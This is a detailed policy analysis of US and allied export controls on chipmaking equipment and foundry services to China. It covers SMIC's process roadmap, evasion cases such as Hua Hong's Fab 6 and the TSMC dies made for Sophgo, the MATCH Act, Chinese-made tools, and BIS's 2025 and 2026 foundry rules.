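Ahmad and Wagner have projected what SMIC's next two processes might look like. N+4 would shrink the standard cell's height to 198 nanometres and reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, matching TSMC's 5-nanometre process of 2020. The M2 pitch would have to shrink to about 35 nanometres, which would require quadruple patterning there too, and probably on M1. They consider each change plausible on its own but expect the combination to be harder than the step from N+2 to N+3. N+5 could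 reach about 164 million transistors per square millimetre by moving the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which requires thinning the wafer and aligning new patterns to the transistors from behind. These are outside projections, not SMIC's announced plans.

Xataka relayed a Taiwanese newspaper's bolder forecast that SMIC would start making 3-nanometre chips for Huawei in 2026. That does not fit Huawei's roadmap. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 960, due in late 2027, to use SMIC's N+3 process, like the 950, and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to be the first on N+4. It also expects TSMC's twofold lead in density to last through 2030.

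Huawei plans to get past this limit by stacking layers of logic, which makes yield even more important because a stack works only if every die in it works. If 70% of phone dies work, about half of two-die stacks will. Epoch AI calculates that at the same defect density, only about 1% of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre dies would work, even if the bonding never failed. Testing the dies before bonding would avoid much of this waste, but it would not make the large dies easier to produce.

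## Keeping equipment out of advanced fabs

Most of the machines that make 7-nanometre chips also make 28-nanometre ones. A government that wants to stop advanced production without closing ordinary factories has to allow sales of the same machine to some Chinese buyers but not others, and then find out where each machine ends up.

There are few suppliers to watch. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan hold 80% to 85% of the world market for chipmaking equipment. That estimate comes from McGuire's testimony to Congress, *Protecting the Foundation* (2025). McGuire worked on technology controls at the White House and now argues for tighter ones at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. He also reports that China bought 90 of ASML's immersion DUV scanners in 2024, about 70% of those the company sold. ASML therefore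 sold only about 130 worldwide that year, and it knew where each one first went into use.

### By fab, by company or by country

US rules combine all three kinds of control. Since October 2022, American exporters have needed a licence to send almost any tool to a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips, even a tool that a mature fab could use. The Entity List adds a licence requirement for named companies. Some machines, chiefly EUV scanners and the more advanced tools for etching and depositing films, need a licence for any destination in China.

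| Control | What the exporter must know | What the regulator must verify | Mature-node sales lost | Usual evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By fab | What the building makes now and will make later | Which machines and wafers are inside, year after year | Few, since the owner's older fabs can still buy | Deliver to a neighbouring fab or a warehouse, or convert the fab later |
| By company | Who owns or directs the buyer | Shareholders, managers and shared sites | All sales to the listed companies' older fabs | Set up a company that is not on the list |
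| By country | The model of the machine and where it is going | That the machine does not reach China through another country | All sales of that machine to China, including to foreign-owned fabs | Buy through third countries, import parts or build the machine at home |

Controls on individual fabs cost toolmakers the least business, but they depend on knowing what each fab makes, which outsiders rarely know. BIS officials need permission from the Chinese authorities to inspect a fab in China, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. One inspection is also not enough, because an etching machine can work for 20 years and its owner can change what it is used to make at any time.

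Under company controls, officials research ownership instead of carrying out inspections, and they can do much of this work from Washington. These controls are blunter because they also affect older chips, from which SMIC earns most of its money. BIS has softened the controls by treating some of SMIC's listed subsidiaries, including the one in Tianjin, more leniently than the parent. McGuire objects that this lets equipment into the group.

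A country-wide control is much simpler to run. The exporter only has to check the model number and delivery address, and a lithography machine is too large and too dependent on its maker's engineers to smuggle easily. McGuire would extend country-wide controls to every tool that can process 300-millimetre wafers, which would also slow the growth of China's mature chip production. He considers this a second benefit because he wants to limit China's share of that market too, but it would be a drawback for a government concerned only with AI.

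The IAPS primer judges the country-wide ban on EUV machines to be the most effective equipment control so far. EUV machines are also the easiest to control, because mature fabs have no use for them and so the ban cost toolmakers almost no ordinary sales. Immersion DUV scanners are harder to control because every 28-nanometre fab needs them.

### The track between SMIC's buildings

*Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), a SemiAnalysis report, describes two SMIC fabs connected by a "wafer bridge" with an automated overhead track. BIS had put one fab on the Entity List for making advanced logic, but the other could still import dual-use tools because it officially ran only older processes.

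Modern fabs move wafers in sealed boxes along rails under the ceiling, and the bridge extends those rails into the next building. Many of the thousand or more steps in making a 7-nanometre wafer, such as cleaning it or depositing an ordinary film, do not need a machine specific to that node. SMIC could send a wafer next door for one of these steps and bring it back within hours. The imported machine would never leave the address on its export papers, so an inspector who checked serial numbers would find nothing wrong. To detect the violation, the inspector would need the factory's own log of each wafer's route.

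Satellite images can show that a track exists but not what travels along it. Patel and colleagues offer no wafer records, and argue instead that SMIC is unlikely to have built such a track and left it idle. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much advanced production depends on the second building.

They also describe a simpler method, in which a supplier delivers tools to a warehouse and the buyer later moves them to any fab it chooses. McGuire names newer SMIC sites in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin that were not on the Entity List in late 2025. SMIC describes them as 28-nanometre fabs, but McGuire says evidence suggests they are working at nodes well below that. An exporter's liability depends largely on what it knew, so SMIC's public description protects the seller even if it is false.

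### Hua Hong changes its product

Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, has mainly made mature chips. Its subsidiary Huali runs 28- and 22-nanometre processes at Fab 6 in Shanghai, according to Huali's website. In 2025 engineers there began developing a 7-nanometre process with help from SiCarrier, a Huawei-backed toolmaker.

McGuire warned Congress about Huali's 7-nanometre work that November, and Reuters reported in March 2026 that the group had developed technology suitable for AI chips. In late April the Commerce Department sent letters ordering at least a handful of suppliers to halt certain shipments to Fab 6 and to a second site, 8a, which is thought to be under construction. Newsmax's *US Halts Chip Tool Shipments to China's Hua Hong* (2026), a Reuters story, identifies Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA as likely recipients of the letters. The letters came five months after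 McGuire's warning, and the fab kept any equipment it had received in the meantime.

Fab 6 was making 28-nanometre chips when it bought its machines, so its suppliers need not have broken any rule or been deceived. Even a perfect inspection on the day of delivery would have cleared the sale. The wafer bridge lets a company misuse a machine while the fab that houses it remains a mature fab, but at Hua Hong the fab itself changed, which no check at the time of export can prevent.

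The letters bind only the companies that receive them. BIS can turn such letters into general rules, as it did with those it sent in 2022, but under the Trump administration it has not always done so. McGuire welcomed these letters but said they would have no effect unless they also covered shipments from American toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries. Hua Hong may also be able to buy replacements from other foreign firms or from Chinese ones. One of Newsmax's sources thought suppliers could lose billions of dollars in sales.

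Huali plans to start with about 3,000 wafers a month. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, that output would supply enough working dies for about 64,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT processors, or roughly 32,000 H100-equivalents. A new line would have a lower yield at first, and Huawei would still have to obtain the memory.

### Huawei's unlisted neighbours

Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, so it cannot easily buy tools in its own name. Patel and colleagues traced a network of chipmakers that they say Huawei controls, and estimated that these firms would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022. That would have made the network the fourth-largest buyer in the world. More than half of the equipment came from American companies.

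Several unlisted fabs stand beside listed ones. Pengjin High-Tech, officially a maker of gallium nitride chips, was building its cleanroom across the street from PXW, an advanced logic producer that BIS had listed. Pengjin could import nearly all the equipment that PXW could not, except a few machines such as EUV scanners. A year later, McGuire still found unlisted Huawei affiliates across the street from listed fabs. These accounts do not prove that the neighbours share machines, but they give BIS good reason to presume it.

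Registering a new company takes less time than adding one to the Entity List. BIS listed SwaySure, SiEn and Pensun, three firms with ties to Huawei, in December 2024, after they had bought large amounts of equipment. McGuire cites a finding by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that five fabs now under comprehensive US controls, including SwaySure and SiEn, were among the top thirty customers of every major toolmaker between 2022 and 2024. Much of that trade was legal at the time. The suspended Affiliates Rule would automatically cover new companies that are majority-owned by listed ones, but not a fab that Huawei directs and a local government owns.

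### Foreign factories and fines

Toolmakers also found a gap in the controls on equipment made abroad. According to Patel and colleagues, Lam Research could not ship a certain etching chamber to China from its American factories, but it could legally sell the same chamber from Malaysia, even to a listed fab, as long as no American took part. In December 2024 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to such sales. The extension covers foreign-made tools that contain any American content or a chip made with American technology, which in practice means every tool. It exempts 33 allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. McGuire reports that American toolmakers' sales to restricted fabs slowed in the three months after the change.

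BIS also punishes unlicensed sales after the fact. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million to settle charges that it had used its South Korean subsidiary to send ion implanters, which embed charged atoms in silicon, to SMIC without the necessary licences. The penalty was about twice the value of the goods.

Whether a fine of that size deters depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a seller earns a profit m on each dollar of sales and pays two dollars if BIS catches it, which happens with probability q. The sale loses money on average only if

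2q > m

If a violation earns a profit of 50 cents on the dollar, the chance of being caught has to exceed 25% for fines to deter it. BIS probably finds far fewer than a quarter of well-hidden diversions inside China, but a large American company that ships machines through its own subsidiary leaves records that investigators can demand. Fines therefore deter toolmakers more effectively than the Chinese companies that move the tools afterwards.

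### Buying ahead of the rules

The House Select Committee counted $38 billion of equipment sales to China in 2024. McGuire puts sales at over $20 billion for the three American companies, $11.5 billion for ASML and $5.5 billion for Tokyo Electron. His total is slightly lower because he gives minimum figures. Each of the five companies earned about 40% of its revenue in China.

Most of this equipment went legally to mature fabs and memory makers, so the total is weak evidence that the controls failed. The identity of the buyers is stronger evidence. Between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese customers that American firms could not sell to, while their total revenue from China grew by 50%.

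Chinese companies also bought early because they expected tighter rules. They bought 15 to 20 immersion scanners a year in 2021 and 2022, and 90 in 2024. *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, a December 2026 opinion article in the Hindustan Times, cites an estimate that Chinese fabs now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. The rush has since eased. China's share of ASML's sales fell from about 40% in 2024 to 29.1% in 2025, and the company expects about 20% this year, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026).

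The stock of 340 scanners is large compared with what advanced production needs. At the throughput estimated for SMIC's first 7-nanometre fab, one scanner can support about 2,000 wafers a month, so China would need about 50 scanners, or 15% of the stock, to reach its goal of 100,000 advanced wafers a month. Newer processes need more exposures per wafer, and some of the scanners probably align too poorly for critical layers, but even 100 scanners would be less than a third of the stock.

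A ban on further scanner sales would therefore not stop China from reaching its goal for AI chips, but it would force China to choose between making those chips and making the older ones that the same scanners now print. A shortage of the etching, deposition and inspection machines that multi-patterning also needs may constrain China sooner, because American companies are leading suppliers of all three.

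### Keeping installed machines running

A scanner needs constant servicing after delivery. Engineers replace worn parts of the laser and optics, correct the alignment as components drift, and install software that improves speed or accuracy. A ban on this servicing is the only export control that affects machines already in China.

The United States has barred its citizens and companies from servicing equipment at advanced Chinese fabs since October 2022. The Netherlands and Japan mostly have no such ban. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that ASML and Tokyo Electron can still service tools in fabs known to make advanced chips, even tools they could no longer sell there. McGuire reports that foreign engineers keep a permanent presence at some SMIC and Huawei sites.

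He thinks China probably could not keep its DUV scanners running without ASML. Patel and colleagues expected that if the US cut off all tools with American content, along with their servicing, existing fabs would be severely handicapped or even inoperable within six months. The effects were milder in a partial test in 2022, when the American firms Lam, Applied Materials and KLA withdrew their engineers from SMIC's most advanced fab. SMIC still introduced N+2 the following year and N+3 in 2025, so its own staff, or substitutes, evidently kept the American machines working. But scanners may be harder to maintain without the manufacturer, and ASML never left, so the six-month forecast has not been fully tested.

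China could also strip some scanners for parts to keep others running. Suppose, for illustration, that without ASML a fifth of the working machines failed beyond local repair each year. Of 340, about 139 would still work after four years and 57 after eight. China could then keep 50 scanners making AI chips for most of a decade if it gave up nearly all other production that needs these machines. Advanced output would fall faster than the number of working machines, because scanners would lose accuracy before they broke down completely, and 7-nanometre layers tolerate much smaller errors than 28-nanometre ones.

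A servicing ban also has disadvantages for enforcement. Foreign engineers inside a fab can see what their machines are doing, and most advanced tools send some operating data back to their makers. Patel and colleagues list the loss of this information among the drawbacks of a complete cutoff, though they doubt the information is worth much because Chinese security law restricts what companies can pass on. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography veteran quoted in the Hindustan Times article, expects that a Chinese toolmaker would take over the abandoned scanners, hire ASML's local staff and dismantle the machines to learn from them.

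As a middle course, BIS could license repairs at a 28-nanometre fab on condition that ASML's engineers report any sign of advanced production, and revoke the licence if they reported any. This would give BIS regular information from inside the fab, which it cannot otherwise get without Beijing's consent.

### The MATCH Act

BIS has not substantively updated its equipment controls since December 2024, according to ChinaTalk, and Congress is trying to do so instead. In April 2026, members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in both chambers.

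According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the bill would ban sales of certain machines, mainly immersion DUV scanners, to anyone in China. It would also restrict all fabs, subsidiaries and affiliates of companies named in the statute. A subsidiary founded next year would therefore be covered without any action by BIS. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports that supporters want to stop these companies from buying equipment for an older fab and later moving it to an advanced one.

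American companies make no immersion scanners, so the bill depends on foreign governments or on American power over foreign firms. Officials would have 60 days to identify the equipment and fabs concerned, and 150 days to persuade allies to adopt equivalent rules. The Senate text allows up to 90 more days. If talks failed, the Commerce Department would apply US rules to the foreign machines directly.

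The bill has narrowed since April.

| Provision | April 2026 | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Machines banned throughout China | Immersion DUV scanners and cryogenic etching tools | Immersion DUV scanners |
| Companies named | SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, in ChinaTalk's account |
| Servicing restricted machines | Policy of refusing licences | US permission required, with no outright ban |

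If the final text keeps the shorter list of companies, Fab 6 would probably still qualify, since the bill also covers any advanced Chinese fab, according to ChinaTalk. But officials would have to show that Fab 6 makes advanced chips, so for Hua Hong the bill would have the same weakness as the present rules.

The softer wording on servicing, which Eastland calls a small win for toolmakers, came during the final negotiations. Its value depends on which repairs BIS approves and how quickly, as tradingcenter.it's *ASML, l'Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act* notes for ASML's investors. The Dutch government rejected the compromise on 4 December.

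By 5 December, congressional leaders had cleared the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act for inclusion in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet published or passed the final bill, so the MATCH Act was likely to become law but had no legal force.

Its timetable would allow another round of stockpiling. If the president signed it in late December and negotiators used all 240 days, the controls on foreign machines would begin in late August 2027. At the 2024 rate, Chinese fabs could buy another 59 immersion scanners by then, more than the roughly 50 needed for the 100,000-wafer goal. Dutch licensing and ASML's production schedule would limit these purchases, but an immediate freeze on deliveries during the talks would prevent stockpiling more reliably.

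### What toolmakers and their customers could lose

Opponents of the bill object first to its effect on the supply of ordinary chips. The Hindustan Times article puts China's share of the world's 28-nanometre chips at about two-thirds and warns that a ban on new scanners would tighten supply for carmakers and electronics firms. That share is much higher than SEMI's figure of 37% for capacity between 22 and 40 nanometres, perhaps partly because 28 nanometres is a narrower category. Existing fabs would keep producing as long as their scanners worked, so the harm would come mainly from lost expansion. Buyers of older memory chips would be affected first, because prices are already high and the industry is counting on new Chinese supply.

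Toolmakers say lost sales would also weaken their research. American companies made a similar argument in 2024, and two members of Congress from California wrote that year that some firms risked a "death spiral". Patel and colleagues responded with two years of company accounts, which showed that revenue had stayed near its record during a downturn, margins had widened and research spending had held up. Applied Materials' finance chief had also told investors that equipment barred from China would go to customers elsewhere.

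Those accounts are weaker evidence about the MATCH Act than they seem. The 2022 and 2023 controls still allowed most sales to China, and stockpiling is one reason the toolmakers did so well. A ban on nearly all immersion scanners would cause ASML a much larger loss. But China's share of ASML's sales has already fallen by half since 2024, and chipmakers outside China are building fabs as fast as they can.

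Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, argues that the ban would speed up China's development of rival machines. It probably would, since Chinese fabs prefer proven foreign tools and would buy more domestic ones if they couldn't get them. But continued sales have not held Chinese toolmakers back. Bernstein, a broker, estimates that their share of the domestic market rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, despite record imports in 2024. Foreign machines also give Chinese engineers something to copy. Patel and colleagues report that Chinese fabs often install a domestic machine beside a foreign one, run the same experiments on both, and use the foreign machine's results to calibrate the domestic one.

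### Chinese-made machines

China has made much more progress on some types of equipment than on others, and announcements often don't make clear whether a machine is a prototype or one that a fab can rely on.

| Equipment | Position in late 2026 | Main thing still to show |
|---|---|---|
| Etching tools from AMEC | On sale, with Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly testing them | Performance in the hardest steps |
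| Immersion DUV scanner from Aishengna | First machines delivered for trials at 28 nanometres | Accuracy and reliability over thousands of wafers |
| Complete EUV machine in Shenzhen | Prototype that generates light | A working chip |
| EUV light source from Langdao Silex | Prototype of one component | More than 30 times the power |

Etching is one of China's strongest areas in chipmaking equipment. Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea's two large memory makers, reportedly began testing tools from the Shanghai company AMEC about two years ago for their factories in China, to protect themselves against tighter American rules (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly test AMEC tools*). If they adopt the tools, controls meant for Chinese chipmakers will have brought a Chinese toolmaker two of the industry's most demanding customers.

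Lithography is much further behind. The state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna has begun producing immersion DUV scanners and plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported in July that Aishengna had delivered the first five. Having machines in customers' fabs is a clear advance on the earlier SSA/800-10W from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, whose use in production nobody has confirmed.

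Fab trials are only the start of qualification. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase noted that high-volume production depends on yield, alignment, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers. A scanner that works at 28 nanometres may still align too poorly for multi-patterning at 7. James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, puts the first viable Chinese scanner for 7 nanometres in 2038. That seems late for a company already delivering machines, though ASML's long lead makes a date in the next two or three years unlikely too. James also reports that Chinese suppliers have under 1% of the market for the light-sensitive resist these scanners need, so a fab with a domestic machine would still depend on imported resist.

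In the meantime, 20 scanners a year would add only modestly to the 340 already in China. Aishengna could weaken the controls more, and sooner, by supplying 28-nanometre fabs, which would free their ASML machines for advanced production even if its own scanners never printed a 7-nanometre layer.

Chinese toolmakers also rely on foreign parts. BIS has put most of these companies on the Entity List, but McGuire says Japanese and other allied suppliers remain largely free to sell them components, and many tools can use competing parts from several makers. Patel and colleagues counted fewer than 100 critical components worth restricting, including radio-frequency generators and the stages that move masks. They found in 2024 that the rules banned EUV scanners from China but not the Zeiss optics inside them. Controls on such parts would reach machines that China builds itself, which a ban on finished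 tools cannot do.

The Shenzhen EUV prototype dates from early 2025 and can generate EUV light, but it has not made a working chip. Beijing's target for a working chip is 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*, which summarises reporting by the Korea Herald. Experts the Korea Herald interviewed doubted that China could build a commercially viable machine within ten years.

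Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, announced a separate EUV light source in 2026. It claims an output of more than 15 watts for over 100 hours, with about 90% of the parts made in China. Commercial machines need roughly 500 watts. Exposing a wafer takes longer at lower power, so a scanner that prints 200 wafers an hour at 500 watts would print roughly ten at 15 watts. A weak source could still help engineers test mirrors and resists.

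ASML delivered its first EUV prototypes to research centres in 2006, and chipmakers did not use the technology in volume until the end of the 2010s. Chinese engineers may need less time because they know which approach worked and some of them used to work for ASML. If they made their first chip with a domestic EUV machine in 2030 and then needed half as long as ASML did, Chinese fabs would reach volume production with it in about 2036.

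## Checking who a foundry's customers are

A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced AI chips can still rent time on chips abroad, have chips diverted through a third country, or design its own and have a foreign foundry make them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Using a foreign foundry lets the company avoid relying on the Chinese foundry SMIC, which has old scanners and low yields. Huawei appears to have obtained nearly three million dies from TSMC this way, even though US rules barred TSMC from supplying it.

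### What a foundry can see

A foundry needs the complete layout of a chip to make the masks, so it knows a lot about the silicon but much less about what happens to it after delivery.

| What the foundry needs to know | How it can find out | Where the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Process node | It runs the process itself | Nowhere |
| Die area | It measures the layout | Nowhere |
| Transistors in the finished product | It multiplies die area by the density of the process | Another firm may package several dies together |
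| Computing speed | It asks the customer or studies the design file | The customer may lie, and the contract may forbid the study |
| Who placed the order | It checks company registers and sanctions lists | A front company can have real offices, staff and products |
| Who will own the finished chip | It asks the customer | It has no independent way to check |

A chip's speed is hard to judge even from its design file. It depends on the number of arithmetic units, which an engineer could count with some effort, but also on the clock rate and on how many units the customer switches on. BIS (2025) acknowledged this difficulty in the preamble to its January 2025 foundry rule, and also acknowledged that contracts stop foundries from analysing confidential files.

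Many customers send their finished wafers to a specialist packaging and testing company, known in the rules as an OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test). The foundry then cannot tell whether a die will be sold alone or joined to a second die and several stacks of memory.

In October 2023, BIS tried to help foundries by adding a red flag to its guidance, which told them to suspect any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance thresholds, so the guidance didn't help foundries with orders for chips just under that number.

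### The dies TSMC made for Sophgo

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, when the foreign direct product rule took full effect. In October 2024 TechInsights opened an Ascend 910B, Huawei's next AI processor after the cutoff, and found a die made by TSMC. Outsiders had generally assumed that SMIC was making the processor.

TechInsights told TSMC, which informed the Commerce Department. The die matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo that month, according to Reuters. Sophgo had ties to Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency-mining machines, and sold AI chips of its own, so a large order for AI dies would not have looked strange. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei and said it had given TSMC a detailed report to prove it. It has not publicly explained how the matching die got into Huawei's processor.

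The first estimates of how many of the dies TSMC had made came in 2025. US officials told CSIS that it had made more than two million and that Huawei had all of them. Lennart Heim, then at the research institute RAND, estimated nearly three million. SemiAnalysis estimated about 2.9 million and valued the wafers at around $500 million.

Huawei can use one die in a 910B or two in a 910C, so all 2.9 million dies would be enough for 1.45 million 910Cs. CSIS's industry sources said about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, which would leave 1.09 million, with the computing power of about 860,000 H100s. That is almost as much as Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire production in 2026. Dies keep well in storage, so Huawei could package them as it obtained memory.

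The Commerce Department moved quickly to restrict future orders. In November 2024 it ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips at 7 nanometres and below to Chinese customers. In January 2025 it put Sophgo on the Entity List, in a batch of 14 Chinese and two Singaporean companies. That month the South China Morning Post reported that TSMC had also dropped PowerAIR, a customer in Singapore, after a review raised similar concerns.

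The investigation of TSMC has moved more slowly. Reuters reported in April 2025 that the company could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, because the law allows fines of up to twice the value of an illegal sale. By the end of 2025 the department had announced neither charges nor a settlement. A fine of $1 billion would equal about two days of TSMC's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Losing access to American equipment would hurt TSMC far more, but Washington could hardly impose that penalty on the company that makes Nvidia's chips.

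BIS could not recall the dies, so it tried to make them harder to use outside China. US law forbids anyone to deal in goods they know were exported illegally. In May 2025 BIS advised companies handling advanced Chinese-designed chips to check that the designer had lawfully sent its production technology to the foundry and that the foundry had lawfully released the chips, according to Mondaq's *BIS reverses course on AI diffusion rule*. This may discourage a Malaysian data centre from buying Ascend processors, but it makes little difference to a Chinese one.

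### The January 2025 rule

BIS published its foundry rule in January 2025, three months after the Ascend teardown. The rule relies on facts that a foundry can measure, and gives much less weight to what the customer says. A foundry or packaging company works through it in this order:

1. It checks whether the chip is advanced logic, meaning that it uses a 16/14-nanometre process or a newer one, or any process with non-planar transistors. A 28-nanometre chip with flat transistors needs no further check under this rule.
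2. It presumes that an advanced logic chip is a data-centre chip in the upper tier of the controls, whatever the customer calls it.
3. It looks up the designer. If BIS has approved the designer, or the designer qualifies as "authorised", the foundry can accept the designer's own account of the chip's performance.
4. If the designer has neither status, the foundry can clear the chip by transistor count. Either the foundry has to package the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, or a packaging company on BIS's approved list has to do it. Whichever firm packages the chip must attest that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
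5. If the chip still does not qualify, the foundry has to treat it as controlled and get a licence wherever the rules require one for such chips.

The first approved list had 33 designers, among them Nvidia, Apple, MediaTek and Infineon. Authorised status was for companies that BIS had not yet vetted. Until 13 April 2026, a designer qualified if it was headquartered in Taiwan or an allied country and had no parent in China or another embargoed country. After that date, the January 2025 text also required the designer to apply for approval, and its authorised status lapsed 180 days after it applied.

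Foundries must also report to BIS every quarter on the authorised designers that order controlled chips, giving the name and quantity of each product. For each of these customers, they must complete a form with questions such as whether a freight company is listed as the final destination, or whether anyone seems to be paying too much. BIS gave this work to foundries because few of them can make such chips, while there are many more designers and packaging companies.

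The limit of 30 billion transistors rises for chips without high-bandwidth memory, to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. For each die, the rule estimates the number of transistors as

transistor count = die area × transistor density of the process

and adds up the results for all the dies in the package. The density is the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre, not the number that the designer actually used. A customer therefore cannot lower the count by understating what is in the design.

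The table applies the rule to a phone processor that Xiaomi introduced in 2025 and to the die that Sophgo ordered. The densities are approximate.

| | Xiaomi XRING O1 | Sophgo's order |
|---|---|---|
| Process | TSMC 3 nm | TSMC 7 nm |
| Die area | 109 mm² | 665 mm² |
| Density | 220 million per mm² | 91 million per mm² |
| Transistor count under the rule | 24 billion | 61 billion |
| Designer's headquarters | China | China |
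| Result in January 2025 | Passes if TSMC or an approved company packages it outside China | Fails |

Xiaomi says its chip has 19 billion transistors, so the rule's method overstates the number by about a quarter. The overstatement is useful for the Ascend die. If Huawei packed transistors about as densely as Nvidia did in the 7-nanometre A100, the die has only about 44 billion, and an accurate count would have put it under the old red flag of 50 billion.

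Under the rule, the foundry can stop the order without discovering Huawei's involvement. Sophgo is Chinese, so it could not have been an approved or authorised designer, and the die is twice the permitted size. The rule would also have stopped the same order from an honest Chinese company.

A transistor count is only a rough substitute for a performance test. Nvidia's H100 has a performance density of 19.4 and uses a variant of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which fits about 138 million transistors into a square millimetre. A 210-square-millimetre chip of the same design would count as 29 billion transistors and have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 4,100. That puts it in the upper tier of the controls, so exporting it to China would require a licence. But a packaging company that only counted transistors could clear it in good faith, and a customer willing to buy four times as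 many of these chips as H100s could get substantial computing power from them.

### What changed in November 2026

BIS's November 2026 rule, which also covers rented computing and shipments to five more countries, closed much of that gap. According to National Law Review (2026), a chip can no longer be cleared by its transistor count if its designer, or the designer's ultimate parent, is in one of the five newly controlled countries, such as Singapore, or in BIS's country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, which include China and Russia. A designer in any of these countries now generally has to be approved or authorised.

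A company headquartered in China cannot become an approved designer, so TSMC would now need a licence to ship Xiaomi's phone processor, even though the chip has not changed.

The wider country list is aimed at front companies. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이형두, 2026) describes the scheme that BIS wants to stop: Chinese investors set up a design company in Southeast Asia, divide an AI processor into pieces below the transistor limit, and order them from a Taiwanese or South Korean foundry. BIS has not said how often this happened.

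The rule also requires a foundry to get a licence before sending a controlled data-centre chip anywhere in the world if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised. An Nvidia processor could go to a German data centre without a licence, but a processor from a start-up that BIS has never vetted might require one.

Israel is the most awkward case. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised, because only companies from Taiwan and two groups of mostly allied countries can. They face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. Israel is also in group D:4. Earlier chip rules exempted it from that group's restrictions, but if the new rule does not do the same for designers, Israeli companies cannot rely on the transistor count either. Many chip engineers in Israel work for Nvidia, Intel and other approved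 American companies, so the independent start-ups will suffer most.

TSMC responded within days by halting some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtains a US licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Chinese designers will mostly have to use TSMC's 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC has also paused shipments to some non-Chinese designers while it checks their status, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*.

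### Phone chips, car chips and start-ups

The chip industry's main complaint is that the rule covers products unrelated to data centres. One of Nikkei's sources said it affected processors for phones, self-driving cars and other consumer products, and would delay shipments to many designers worldwide. The 16- and 14-nanometre processes are about ten years old and are used for televisions and cars. Tom's Hardware describes the presumption about these processes as new, but foundries have had to apply it since January 2025. Until November, though, an ordinary chip could easily escape it.

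BIS chose the 16/14-nanometre line because a foundry always knows which process it is running. Industry had also asked for clearer instructions in its comments on the earlier rules. BIS expected the January 2025 rule to produce only 375 more licence applications a year, since designers from the United States, Taiwan and allied countries account for most of the foundries' revenue. That reasoning was a fair defence of the original rule, but it is weaker for the November version, which removed the way small companies most often avoided needing a licence.

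A start-up can apply for approval, but BIS's criteria favour established companies. Officials consider an applicant's record of complying with export controls and whether it has a long history of buying advanced chips. A two-year-old company in Singapore or Tel Aviv has neither, and it may run out of money while it waits for approval. The rule took effect three days after BIS released it.

South Korean companies have a different worry. Samsung needs more foundry customers, and those it could hope to win include small designers without approved status. 이형두 notes that six of the 24 packaging companies on BIS's approved list are Korean, including Samsung. Their approval is less valuable now that fewer designers can use it.

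BIS could meet many of these objections by restoring the transistor count with a lower limit. A chip with the H100's performance density has a TPP below 1,600, the bottom of the controlled range, if it is smaller than about 82 square millimetres. At 5 nanometres, a chip of that size has 11 billion transistors. A limit of 10 billion would clear many chips for cars and televisions at little risk, although Xiaomi's phone processor would still need a licence. BIS would have to lower the limit as designers got more performance from each transistor.

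Orders that TSMC turns away may also go to SMIC, which would gain customers and practice. In the short run this could help the controls, because SMIC has fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers a month to sell, and Huawei cannot use the ones that go to phone or car chips for its Ascend processors. The benefit would disappear once SMIC had enough capacity for both.

### A few foundries to watch

Outside China, five companies offer processes at 16/14 nanometres or below to other firms: TSMC, Samsung, Intel, GlobalFoundries and UMC. BIS can get to know the compliance staff at all five, read every quarterly report and send inspectors to fabs in friendly countries. This is the only stage of the controls where BIS has so few companies to check and such good access to them.

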